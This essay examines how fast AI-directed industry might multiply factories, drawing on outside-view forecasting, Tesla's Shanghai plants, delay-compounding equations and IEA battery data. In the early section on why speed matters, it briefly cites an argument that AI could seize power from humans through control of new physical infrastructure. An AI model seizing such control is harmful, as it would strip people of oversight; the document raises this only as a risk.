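# Battery, display and vaccine factory growth as a guide to how fast AI-run industry could multiply factories

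## What is being estimated, and why past factories are consulted

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of compounding growth in physical production, in which AI-directed machines build more machines and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, describes how it might work. Machines spread over many factories make parts for other machines, so a large set of them can produce another set like it without any single robot having to copy itself. Each new set adds capacity for the next round of building.

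Ordinary economies do not grow this way, mainly because the supply of labour is limited. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a country that built factories much faster than it does now would have nobody to staff them. The United States therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment. Robots that could do every job in production would remove this limit, because factories could then make workers as well as other goods.

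### Why the speed matters

Writers on AI have paid far more attention to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, than to an industrial explosion. The intelligence explosion runs mostly on software. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run millions of copies, whereas a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to make millions of robots. Building a factory also takes longer than training an AI system. Forethought therefore expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first.

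Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine the materials for chip factories, then build and run the factories, and the extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots. How fast chip factories can multiply therefore affects the supply of computing power as well as goods, and it may also limit how fast the rest of industry can grow. In the comments on Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck on doubling the rest of industry. Binder doubted it, because chip plants make up a small share of the capital such an economy needs, but he added that he had not looked into it in detail.

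The usual way to express the speed is a doubling time, the time in which capacity, output or stock doubles. If a quantity grows by a factor of *m* each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *m*

An industry that multiplies by 1.5 a year doubles in about 20.5 months, and one that multiplies by 2 doubles in 12. Some economic models instead give a continuous growth rate *r*, where the annual multiple *m* = e^*r*, and the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ *r*. Continuous and annual rates are easy to confuse. An industry doubles in about 12 months at a continuous rate of 0.7 per year, but takes nearly 16 months if it grows 70% a year.

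Forecasts of the early doubling time for a fully automated economy mostly fall between several months and a few years, and the consequences differ greatly within that range. The military advantage from a head start, for example, depends on the doubling time. Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production if the economy doubles every year. By the same arithmetic, it would mean sixteen times the production if doubling took six months, and only about 1.6 times if it took three years. The leader in industry might also not be the leader in AI. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the possibility that an authoritarian state loses the race to advanced AI and then wins the industrial one.

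The speed of growth also determines how long people have to react. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 20 months at a six-month doubling time and ten years at a three-year one. Within ten years, a government could pass laws, negotiate a treaty and revise its policy. Forethought also argues that many routes by which AI could seize power from humans involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster growth would, other things equal, bring that danger sooner.

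### Forecasting from similar cases

One could estimate the speed by listing the machines the loop needs, how long each takes to make and what each can produce. This is reasonable, but it has a known weakness. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people judge that combined chance poorly. The result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects will take.

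Kahneman and Tversky called the two methods the internal and external approaches, now usually known as the inside view and the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the outside view as a three-step procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from), works out the spread of outcomes in that class, and decides where in the spread the new case belongs. He illustrates it with Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had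 given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team went ahead anyway and took eight years.

It is a good story but weak evidence. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of that outside-view forecast a fluke, and claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Choosing the class is hard because every case belongs to many classes. Kahneman and Tversky's example is a publisher predicting a book's sales. The publisher could compare the book with all hardcover novels, but these may be too varied for a meaningful comparison. Other books by the same author are a closer match, though the new one could easily sell more or less than any of them. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

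The same choice arises for a chip fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. Manufacturing plants as a whole are a large class with little in common. Past chip fabs are a closer match, but people built them at a pace that suited the chip market, and conditions in a fully automated economy could be very different. Other complex, precise, expensive plants form a class between these two.

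An industrial explosion arguably has no reference class of similar past cases, since no economy has ever run without human labour. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have this problem, such as a 1970s forecast of demand for nuclear energy in 2000. As a partial remedy, they suggested forecasting a different quantity. For example, the costs of development projects in different technologies can't sensibly be compared, but their percentage cost overruns can be compared quite well. Factory growth can be treated the same way. Gigawatt-hours of batteries, square metres of display glass and doses of vaccine have no common unit, but the growth of each can be expressed as an annual multiplier. Being able to compare these multipliers does not mean that the causes behind them are alike.

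### An upper limit or a starting estimate

People who cite a fast precedent may mean that an automated economy could not exceed the fastest past rate. Or they may mean that past rates give a starting estimate, the range to expect before looking at the details of the new case.

Suppose, for example, that five industries, in their best years, multiplied their capacity by 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 a year, so that their doubling times ranged from about 32 months down to 12. Someone forecasts that automated industry will triple every year, doubling about every seven and a half months. If 2.0 is an upper limit, the forecast is wrong, whatever arguments support it. If the five rates are only a starting estimate, a forecaster would begin near 1.5, treat 1.3 to 2.0 as the ordinary range, and ask why automated industry should fall so far outside it. A good enough answer could justify the forecast.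 The choice matters because five years of growth would multiply capacity by about 8 at a rate of 1.5, by 32 at 2.0, and by 243 at 3.0.

New evidence also affects the claims differently. Finding a sixth industry that grew by a factor of 2.5 would disprove the supposed limit of 2.0 but raise the median of the record only from 1.5 to 1.6. Defending a limit requires a reason why nothing could grow faster, such as a construction step that always takes a fixed time. A list of past growth rates does not contain such a reason. Flyvbjerg, an advocate of the outside view, concedes that it may fail to predict extreme outcomes beyond all historical precedent, and an industrial explosion would be such an outcome.

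The two readings do get mixed up in practice. Forethought used biology to estimate the greatest speed that self-reproducing machines might eventually reach. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the note took days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could double. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* had expected "lower bound" there. The commenter is right, at least as a matter of logic, because a population that doubles in days shows that this speed is possible but doesn't rule out a faster one.

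### The precedents forecasters use

Forecasters already use factory history. The clearest case is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI that has one part on reference classes and another headed "inside view". The reference classes include wartime mobilisation, such as US fighter plane production, whose annual growth rose from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 2.8 in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière say they cannot tell whether such cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Demand for a machine that replaces manual labour could be far larger than anything in their table, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Denain and Rivière also assume ordinary human managers and workers, and mostly set aside robots that build robots, so their figures describe growth before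 that feedback loop takes hold.

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is often used as an example. Denain and Rivière put it at eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, while *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* cites it as built in 168 days, or about five and a half months. The figures probably differ because one ends at the first trial cars and the other at the end of construction. Both measure the time to build a single plant, but how quickly the number of such plants can double also depends on how many builders can start at once and whether suppliers can equip them all.

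*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses past records as inputs to a model of the whole economy. Its advanced AI scenario removes all regulatory delay and shortens physical build times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated. It keeps a minimum time for processes that extra labour cannot speed up, such as the hardening of concrete, the growth of cell cultures and the gradual rise in a new chip fab's yield (the share of its chips that work). The model treats the record for a single plant as close to a limit and calculates the economy's growth rate. Forethought uses history more loosely, noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled roughly every two years.

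Battery, display and emergency vaccine production are arguably a better reference class than these, especially for chip fabs. Battery plants coat and assemble thin layers of material in very dry rooms, display plants lay down transistors on large sheets of glass in clean rooms, and vaccine plants work under sterile conditions and close inspection. Companies have copied such production lines many times, under strong demand or, for Covid-19 vaccines, in an emergency. Several of the precedents above lack at least one of these features. Wartime arms production relied heavily on converted car factories, and the small drones of the war in Ukraine came at first from workshops rather than conventional factories.

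No published analysis appears to have tested the three industries together for this purpose. Denain and Rivière again come closest. They use battery plants mainly to estimate how many workers a robot factory would need, and mention Covid-era demand shocks only in their supporting notes, as a more distant comparison.

Anyone who picks these three industries already knows that they grew fast, so their average growth rate is likely to overstate that of a typical complex industry. Kahneman and Tversky described the same effect in companies, where those that did exceptionally well last year will, on average, look somewhat disappointing this year. Automated industry would presumably also face intense demand, which justifies leaving out industries that grew slowly because demand was weak. But industries that had eager buyers and still grew slowly, because their equipment was scarce or their process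 was hard to master, should be included in the comparison.

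## Three measures of how fast factories multiply

Before comparing industries, a forecaster has to decide what to measure. People use "replication rate" for three different quantities:

- build time plus ramp at one plant, where build time runs from groundbreaking to first saleable output, and the ramp is the period after that in which the plant climbs to its planned volume and yield
- the doubling time of an industry's capacity
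- the self-reproduction rate, which is the growth rate of a set of machines and plants that makes all its own inputs and reinvests all its output

An industrial explosion would grow at the self-reproduction rate. Forecasters can't infer that rate from the history of a single industry, because every industry buys inputs from other industries and sells most of what it makes. They use build times and industry doubling times instead, and it is easy to mistake either for the self-reproduction rate.

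### Build time and ramp at one plant

The build time of Tesla's Shanghai car plant depends on which two dates are used. The 168 days in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* originally described the plant's power connection, not its construction. Gasgoo's *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (2019), relaying the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, counted 168 workdays from Tesla's application for a power supply to the first electricity on 17 October 2019. According to the grid company in Caixin Global's *Tesla's China Plant Is Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* (2019), the job took six months and was among its quickest. The count therefore began around April, three months after Tesla broke ground on 7 January. The line carried only enough power for preliminary production, and the supply still had to rise eightfold before the factory could run at capacity.

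Accounts soon differed on what the 168 days measured. According to the subheading of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), Tesla went from permits to a finished plant in 168 working days, but in the article itself the count ended when the power came on. In Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020), it ended with the final electrical work. The word "working" also dropped out at some point, which matters because 168 calendar days is five and a half months, whereas 168 working days take about six and a half months with a six-day week and nearly eight with a five-day week.

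Denain and Rivière's eight-month figure ends at trial production. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) counts ten months until the plant was ready for production, when trial cars were already passing through it but the manufacturing licence was still pending. By the end of December, a little under twelve months after groundbreaking, Tesla (2020) had made just under 1,000 saleable cars. On the strict definition, the build time was therefore between ten and twelve months, about twice the 168-day figure.

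The count could also start earlier. Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019) dates Tesla's agreement with the city to July 2018 and the approval to use the land to October, so those first cars came about 17 months after the agreement. An automated economy might not need such negotiations, but forecasters should leave them out only as a deliberate assumption.

Ramping up production took even longer. According to Tesla's *Q4 and FY2020 Update* (2021), the company raised Model 3 output in Shanghai to over 5,000 cars a week during 2020. That is roughly 250,000 a year, half the 500,000 planned at groundbreaking. Part of the gap arose because Tesla built the site in phases and had only recently started making a second model there.

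Across the road, Tesla later built a "Megafactory" for Megapacks, large batteries that store power for electricity grids. CarNewsChina's *Satellite images illustrate how Tesla completed Shanghai Megafactory in 7 months* (2025) counts the seven months from groundbreaking in May 2024 to trial production in December. *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, published by Lin-gang Special Area, the industrial zone where both plants stand, gives nine months to the first product. Tesla planned to make 10,000 Megapacks a year, each storing more than 3 megawatt-hours, for a total of over 30 gigawatt-hours. Eighteen months after trial production, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) put the plant's installed capacity at 20 gigawatt-hours and described it as still ramping up.

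### Nameplate capacity and output

Nameplate capacity is the amount a plant is designed to make in a year. A new plant can make far less than that. In the autumn of 2019, Tesla listed installed capacity of 150,000 cars a year in Shanghai and 440,000 at its plant in Fremont, California. Shanghai had increased the company's listed capacity by a third but had not yet made a car for sale. In the next quarter, Tesla's total production rose by 9% to roughly 105,000 cars, of which Shanghai made fewer than 1,000.

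Tesla also said at the time that the Shanghai plant had shown it could make more than 3,000 cars a week, which would match the 150,000. But this rate left out battery packs, which the plant had only just begun to make. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) confirms that pack production was still ramping up while everything else ran as expected. Because the weekly rate excludes the slowest step, it is not much use for estimating the plant's output.

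The gap is smaller at a mature plant. Tesla put Shanghai's capacity at over 950,000 cars a year in mid-2026. The plant delivered 851,000 in 2025, according to *Tesla's Shanghai plant powers 52% of automaker's global 2025 deliveries* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026). That is about 90% of capacity, if deliveries are a fair guide to production. The same source gives a record 97,100 deliveries for December. Twelve months at that rate would total nearly 1.17 million, more than a third above the actual figure for the year. Tesla warns that installed capacity differs from the current production rate, for reasons that include equipment breakdowns, component supply, upgrades and regulation.

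Fast growth widens the gap between output and nameplate capacity, because a larger share of the plants are new. If every plant climbed steadily from nothing to full output over its first year, output would be about 95% of nameplate in an industry whose capacity grows 10% a year, and about 72% in one that doubles every year. As long as growth is steady, output and nameplate still grow at the same rate, with output some months behind. The growth estimate goes wrong when growth is speeding up or slowing down, or when someone compares one year's output with another year's nameplate.

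### New build and conversion

Companies can also get capacity for a new product by converting an existing plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of a US car assembly plant takes six to ten months, compared with two years or more for a new plant in most Western countries. Their example is Ford's plant in Louisville, which switched from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. In China, where companies can build a new plant in six to nine months, conversion seems to save little time.

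Converting a factory adds capacity for one product by removing capacity for another, so the number of robot factories can grow while the total number of factories stays the same. Tesla, for example, is now installing its first production lines for Optimus, its humanoid robot, in the part of its Fremont factory where it used to build the Model S and Model X.

The earlier history of the Fremont plant illustrates this. It once belonged to NUMMI, a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota. At the end of 2019 it was making cars at a rate of just over 415,000 a year, which Tesla notes was about the same as in NUMMI's peak year, 2006. Tesla's output there had grown from nothing, but the plant's total output across all makes had only returned to about its 2006 level.

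An automated economy could convert many existing plants in its first years, which might considerably speed up its early growth. It would then run out of plants worth converting. A forecast of sustained compounding therefore has to use the time it takes to build new plants, including the time to make the machines inside them.

### From one plant to an industry

Suppose an industry has ten plants, and a new one takes eight months to build. If there are enough builders and equipment for ten new plants at once, capacity doubles in eight months. If there are only enough for one at a time, doubling takes 80 months, even though each plant still takes eight months to build. To keep doubling every eight months, the industry would have to start ten plants in the first round, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, so its builders and equipment suppliers would have to multiply too.

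Denain and Rivière make a similar calculation for humanoid robots. Making ten million a year would require roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. At 2,000 construction workers per plant, building them all at once would need 40,000 workers. A single crew of 2,000, moving to a new site every eight months, would take more than 13 years.

Production can grow much faster or slower than factory build times suggest. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years because the market is mature and buyers don't want more, though nothing suggests that a robotic arm factory takes nearly that long to build. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, at least as fast as anyone can build a new factory. This is possible because the industry made only about 16,000 robots in 2025, and a company making a few hundred can probably expand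 a lot before it needs another building.

The Shanghai car plant was built quickly, but its capacity then doubled slowly. Its listed capacity rose from 150,000 cars a year in late 2019 to over 950,000 in mid-2026, or about one doubling every two and a half years. Presumably Tesla was expanding to suit the car market and could have gone faster.

A small industry can also grow quickly by drawing on larger ones. A humanoid robot needs about six planetary gearboxes, which reduce a motor's speed to increase its turning force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of these gearboxes would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other buyers. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids produced in 2025, or about five doublings. At the present pace, humanoid makers would reach that limit in two and a half years, and could then grow only as fast as the gearbox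 supply. In Denain and Rivière's baseline, gearbox output doubles by 2028 and again by 2030, so the humanoid doubling time would lengthen from six months to about two years. They think a demand shock could raise gearbox output much faster.

So an industry's doubling time may be longer than a self-reproducing system's, because demand limits the industry's growth, or shorter, because outside suppliers did much of the work. The Megafactory also depends on outside suppliers. It assembles battery cells that two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, make in their own plants, so its seven months don't include the time needed to build those plants.

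### What delay does to compounding

The self-reproduction rate depends on both build time and how much new capital existing capital can produce. Suppose factories worth $100 billion can make $100 billion of new factories and machines in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. The rate at which capital produces new capital is then *r* = 1 per year. If new capital came into use immediately, the stock would double in 8.3 months.

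Now let each unit of new capital take a time *τ* to come into use. The capital that enters service today is what the factories produced *τ* years ago, when there were fewer of them. If *K*(*t*) is the stock in use,

d*K*/d*t* = *r* × *K*(*t* − *τ*)

When the stock grows steadily at a continuous rate *λ*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*λτ*) at the earlier date. Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

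*λ* = *r* × e^(−*λτ*)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. One can solve the equation by guessing a value for *λ* and using each result as the next guess. With *r* = 1 and *τ* = 0.5, a first guess of *λ* = 1 gives 0.61 on the right-hand side. Using 0.61 gives 0.74, then 0.69, and the values settle at about 0.70, which means doubling in about 12 months. With *τ* = 2, *λ* is about 0.43, which means doubling in about 20 months.

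The same calculation for larger values of *r* gives these doubling times in months:

| Delay *τ* | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 11.8 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 14.7 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

Without delay, factories that are ten times as productive make growth ten times as fast. With a delay of two years, they make it only 2.6 times as fast. Rearranging the equation shows why:

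*λ* = ln(*r*/*λ*) ÷ *τ*

Productivity is inside a logarithm, while the delay divides the whole expression. In the bottom right-hand case, with *r* = 10 and a two-year delay, capital doubles every 7.5 months. Halving the delay shortens the doubling time to 4.8 months. Achieving the same through productivity alone would require raising *r* to about 57. In general, a 1% cut in delay speeds growth more than a 1% gain in productivity once *r* × *τ* exceeds e, about 2.7. The delay at which this happens is 2.7 years for *r* = 1 and six and a half months for *r* = 5.

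All the doubling times in the bottom row are shorter than the two-year delay, which is possible because plants under construction overlap. At *r* = 1 and *τ* = 2, the capital under construction is about 1.35 times the capital in use, and all of it enters use within two years. A construction step of fixed length therefore doesn't cap the growth rate unless *r* is also capped, though further gains require very large increases in *r*.

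Productivity can matter as much as construction speed. With a delay of eight months, a system of plants doubles in about 13 months if *r* is 1. If the plants need five times as much capital for the same output, *r* is 0.2 and doubling takes nearly four years.

The delay in the equation is the average wait between spending and output, which differs from the build time. Builders who spend evenly over ten months tie up the average dollar for only five. If output then climbs steadily to full volume over a year, the ramp adds about six months, for a total of eleven. At *r* = 1 the system would double in about 14 months, compared with 11 if the ramp were left out of the calculation. The equation also treats all capital as one good with one delay, but models of a whole economy need a separate delay for each industry.

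### Reading a claimed replication rate

1. Decide whether the number is a build time, an industry's growth rate or a self-reproduction rate. An eight-month build time does not mean that capacity multiplies by 2.8 a year.
2. Find the start and end dates, and check whether the count is in calendar days or working days.
3. See whether the count ends at trial production, first sales or planned volume, and whether it leaves out any component.
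4. Check whether the builders began with an empty site. If they converted a plant, subtract the capacity that it lost.
5. Compare nameplate with nameplate or output with output, over full years where possible.
6. Compare the number of plants started with the number that already existed, and find out who supplied the equipment and inputs.
7. For a self-reproduction rate, look for *r* and *τ* separately, and check that *τ* includes the ramp.

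## How fast battery and display capacity has grown

Public figures are much better for batteries than for displays, where they cover individual plants better than the industry's growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, publishes world figures for lithium-ion batteries, the kind used in phones, electric vehicles (EVs) and grid storage. It measures factory capacity and output by the total energy that a year's production of cells can store, in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, or 1,000 GWh). One TWh is enough for nearly 17 million car batteries of 60 kilowatt-hours.

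### Battery capacity and output by year

| Year | Nameplate capacity at year end | Growth in capacity | Cells made or demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 0.9 TWh (calculated) | | |
| 2022 | 1.55 TWh | 72% | about 0.55 TWh made (calculated) |
| 2023 | about 2.5 TWh | 45–61% | over 0.8 TWh made |
| 2024 | 3.3 TWh | almost 30% | over 1 TWh demanded |
| 2025 | more than 4 TWh | about 30% | nearly 1.6 TWh demanded |

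The 2022 capacity comes from an IEA briefing, *The State of Clean Technology Manufacturing* (Bermudez Menendez, Delmastro and colleagues, 2023). The IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) gives the 72% growth for that year, which implies about 0.9 TWh at the end of 2021. Figures for the next three years come from the IEA's *Advancing Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2024), *Global EV Outlook 2025* (2025) and *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The 2025 demand figure is an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, quoted in Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*.

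The series has a break in 2023. The IEA reports that companies added almost 780 GWh that year and that the total reached about 2.5 TWh, but adding 780 GWh to the 2022 total of 1,550 GWh gives only 2,330 GWh. The agency presumably revised its 2022 total upwards. Growth in 2023 was 45% if the starting capacity is the new total minus the additions, and 61% if it is the published 2022 total. Either way, 2022 is the fastest year in the table, with growth of 72%, a rate that doubles capacity in about 15 months.

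Nobody sustained that growth for long. From the end of 2021 to the end of 2025, capacity grew roughly 4.5-fold, or about 45% a year, doubling every 22 months. Output grew at much the same rate, with the 800 GWh made in 2023 up 45% from 2022.

Battery output seems to have grown faster than capacity in 2025. According to the IEA, EV battery deployment grew by almost 30% that year, while its share of all battery deployment fell from almost 80% to a little over 70%. Total deployment must therefore have grown by roughly 40%, mostly because grid storage grew so quickly, compared with about 30% for capacity.

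### Longer periods

The best figure for sustained growth comes from the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026). The world deployed six times as many lithium-ion batteries in 2025 as in 2020, measured by the energy they store. Deployment therefore grew by an average factor of 1.43 a year, doubling every 23 months. Deployment of EV batteries alone grew more than sevenfold, or by a factor of at least 1.48 a year.

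Growth was fastest early in those five years. EV battery demand rose from no more than about 170 GWh in 2020 to about 760 GWh in 2023, according to IEA figures, or roughly 65% a year. *Solar Panels and Wind Turbines Are Today's Answer to the Model T*, a 2023 Bloomberg column, gives a slightly higher rate for batteries over the same three years: 72% a year, a figure from the research firm BloombergNEF that included a forecast for the rest of 2023. Growth in EV batteries then slowed to 25% in 2024 and was almost 30% in 2025.

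The battery industry's average growth is much slower over a longer period. The IEA's *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) reports that annual demand rose more than tenfold between 2000 and 2010, and almost 1,000-fold between 2000 and 2025. Demand therefore grew by an average of about 32% a year over the 25 years, doubling every 30 months.

A single company can grow faster than its industry. CATL, the Chinese company that is the world's largest battery maker, reported output of about 52 GWh in 2020, 162 GWh in 2021 and 325 GWh in 2022. Its output tripled in 2021, but its capacity rose only about 2.5-fold, from 69 to 170 GWh. The rest of the gain came from running its plants at about 95% of capacity, up from about 75% in 2020. By 2024 it was making about 516 GWh, ten times as much as four years earlier, which means output grew by an average of nearly 1.8 times a year. These figures are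 rounded, and a forecaster should check them against CATL's annual reports before using them. They also overstate how fast the whole industry could grow, because some of CATL's growth came from winning customers that other battery makers would have supplied.

### The comparison with wartime aircraft

In its *Net Zero Roadmap*, the IEA compares clean energy technologies with some of the fastest industrial expansions of the past. It uses average annual growth:

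- US aircraft production, 1939–44: 75%
- EV batteries, 2010–20: 70%
- Ford's Model T, 1910s: 34%
- solar panels, 2010–20: 24%

Battery capacity grew 70% a year, doubling in just under 16 months, compared with 15 months for aircraft at 75% a year. Battery growth lasted ten years rather than five, so the total increase was 200-fold, against about 16-fold for aircraft.

I would not read this as evidence that battery factories can multiply as fast as a war economy can build aircraft. The comparison covers only EV batteries, and hardly anyone was buying electric cars in 2010. But the phone and laptop battery industry was already large, with working processes, trained staff and equipment suppliers.

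If demand for all lithium-ion batteries was more than ten times its 2000 level in 2010 and almost 1,000 times that level in 2025, it grew less than 100-fold in between. It grew sixfold in the last five of those years, which leaves at most a 17-fold increase from 2010 to 2020. That is a factor of about 1.32 a year, or a doubling time of 30 months. EV batteries therefore doubled almost twice as fast as lithium-ion batteries in general. EV battery makers drew on a larger industry, as humanoid robot makers now do for gearboxes.

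The aircraft figure owes much to converted car plants and guaranteed government orders. The IEA warns that no historical analogy fits perfectly, but it takes the aircraft case as a sign that clean technologies could grow faster with more research funding and more concerted government action. That reading seems fair, since the battery industry has never had a buyer willing to take everything it could make at any price.

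### What set the pace in batteries

Demand mattered most, and in China the government did much to create it. According to the IEA, cities bought electric buses and other public vehicles from 2009, giving battery makers their first guaranteed orders. Subsidies for private buyers followed in 2013 and a tax exemption in 2014. EV sales rose from under 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016. The number of Chinese battery makers tripled between 2013 and 2015 and peaked at 217 in 2016.

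From 2015 to 2019, a car qualified for the subsidy only if its battery came from an approved supplier, and all the approved suppliers were Chinese. Battery companies also received cheap land and state-backed capital. The IEA suggests that the large and predictable market may have mattered more than any other intervention, because firms could expand to meet orders instead of building in the hope of finding buyers.

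Investment was high in the years when capacity grew fastest. Companies invested about $110 billion in battery plants in 2023, about 60% more than in 2022, according to the IEA. Nearly 70% of that went into plants due to open in 2024, so the wait between spending and first output was fairly short. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2023* gives project lead times of one to three years for mass-produced clean technologies.

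Raw material supply was harder to expand than factories. Lithium mines increased their output by about 80% between 2020 and 2022, while battery output roughly doubled. The IEA reports that international lithium prices rose more than fivefold between the first half of 2020 and 2022. Even the fastest mines take up to five years from discovery to first production, and typically another three or four to reach full capacity. The shortage didn't last, and by 2024 the lithium price had fallen more than 85% from its peak. But the price spiked in the year of record growth in battery capacity, which suggests that materials would have become a serious constraint if the industry had tried to keep growing that fast.

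Outside East Asia, the main difficulty has been getting plants to work well. A 50 GWh plant can make up to 10 million small cylindrical cells a day, according to the IEA. If one in ten were faulty, the plant would have to reject a million a day. Average yields in China are well above 90%, but a new producer often has to throw away far more of its output than it can afford.

Northvolt, a Swedish company that received Europe's largest investment in a home-grown battery maker, had money and demand but went bankrupt after failing to solve this problem. The IEA blames its low yield and high costs on limited experience, over-ambitious expansion and too many side projects. Tesla, which has far more manufacturing experience, started making its own cells on a large scale only in 2023 and still buys most of its batteries from other companies.

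Experienced firms also ramp up more slowly in countries without a mature battery industry. The IEA attributes this to a shortage of specialised workers and of nearby equipment makers who can fix problems quickly. China, Korea and Japan lead the market for battery-making machines as well as for batteries. A Korean company building a factory in Ohio can ship the machines there, but it is harder to send technicians who know why a coating line has started to produce defects.

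Despite these problems, US capacity doubled in two years to over 200 GWh in 2024, after the government introduced tax credits for producers. The IEA counted nearly 700 GWh more under construction. Korean companies accounted for nearly 70% of the growth in 2024. This suggests that enough money can attract experienced builders to a new location, but we can't tell from it how quickly the world could train more of them.

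World growth rates mostly reflect conditions in China, which has over 80% of battery capacity. Demand and finance seem to have limited growth there for most of the period, and materials were probably a further constraint around 2022. I have found no good evidence that a shortage of machines held back the world total, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether machine makers could have supported much faster growth.

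### When battery capacity outran demand

By 2023, the world's nameplate capacity for making batteries was almost three times demand. The ratio was still about three in 2024, so about two-thirds of that capacity was apparently unused.

Some of that capacity was never available. The IEA warns that most plants can take more than five years from the start of operations to approach their nameplate output. North American companies, for example, own over 35% of US nameplate capacity, excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, but made only about 3% of the batteries in EVs sold in 2025.

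A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Bermudez Menendez and colleagues treat 85% of rated capacity as a typical target for a plant in normal operation. Suppose that plants climb steadily to that level and that industry capacity grows by 45% a year. Industry output will then be about 71% of rated capacity if the climb takes one year, but only 39% if it takes five. In 2023 the industry made about 800 GWh of batteries, or 40% of its average capacity of roughly 2,000 GWh.

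I doubt that slow ramps account for the whole gap, although the arithmetic allows it if they are very slow. Most of the capacity is in China, where the leading firms are experienced and have high yields, and Bermudez Menendez and colleagues attribute the low utilisation to overcapacity. Falling prices are also evidence of overcapacity. Battery packs became 20% cheaper in 2024, the largest fall since 2017, which the IEA attributes to cheap minerals and to competition that squeezed margins. In China, where competition was fiercest, prices fell by nearly 30%.

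Low prices hurt some companies much more than others. The IEA's *The battery industry has entered a new phase* (2025) reports that almost 100 producers remain in China, fewer than half the 2016 peak, and forecasts a further decline. Many makers of cathode material, the most expensive ingredient in a cell, have been losing money since 2023 but have kept expanding. Korea's SK On has repeatedly reported operating losses, and its larger rival LG Energy Solution would have made a loss in 2024 without US tax credits. CATL, meanwhile, had an operating margin of 18% in 2025.

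Investors had begun to pull back before prices fell in 2024. In the second and third quarters of 2023, companies announced new battery capacity at little more than a third of the monthly rate of the preceding period, according to Bermudez Menendez and colleagues. Growth in installed capacity then slowed to about 30% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025.

The slower 30% rate is a poor guide to how fast companies can build battery plants, since the industry already had too many. The 72% growth in 2022 is more informative, because builders expected demand to keep soaring and spent accordingly. But that figure measures nameplate capacity, and usable capacity probably grew more slowly that year.

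### Displays

Display makers usually measure capacity by the area of glass they can process in a year. Each plant handles sheets of one size and cuts them into screens. Larger sheets yield more screens for roughly the same number of steps.

Research firms track this capacity plant by plant, but they sell the full data to subscribers. The press mostly reports isolated totals and forecasts, with varying definitions. These are a poor basis for an annual multiplier, so I give no growth figure for world or Chinese display capacity, because a guess could be mistaken for a measurement. The plant sizes and dates below are round figures from company announcements. They show the scale and timing well enough, but need checking before anyone uses them in a model.

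Part of the display industry's early growth came from using larger sheets of glass rather than building more factories. In 2002, the largest sheets in production measured about 1.2 square metres. In 2009, Sharp opened a plant in Sakai, Japan, that used sheets of about 9 square metres. The largest sheet had grown by a third each year, doubling about every 29 months. Sheet size alone doesn't determine total capacity, which also depends on how many plants there are and how many sheets each can process, but its growth shows that an industry can raise its output per plant very quickly for a while. That growth then slowed sharply, and the largest sheets today are only about a tenth bigger than Sharp's.

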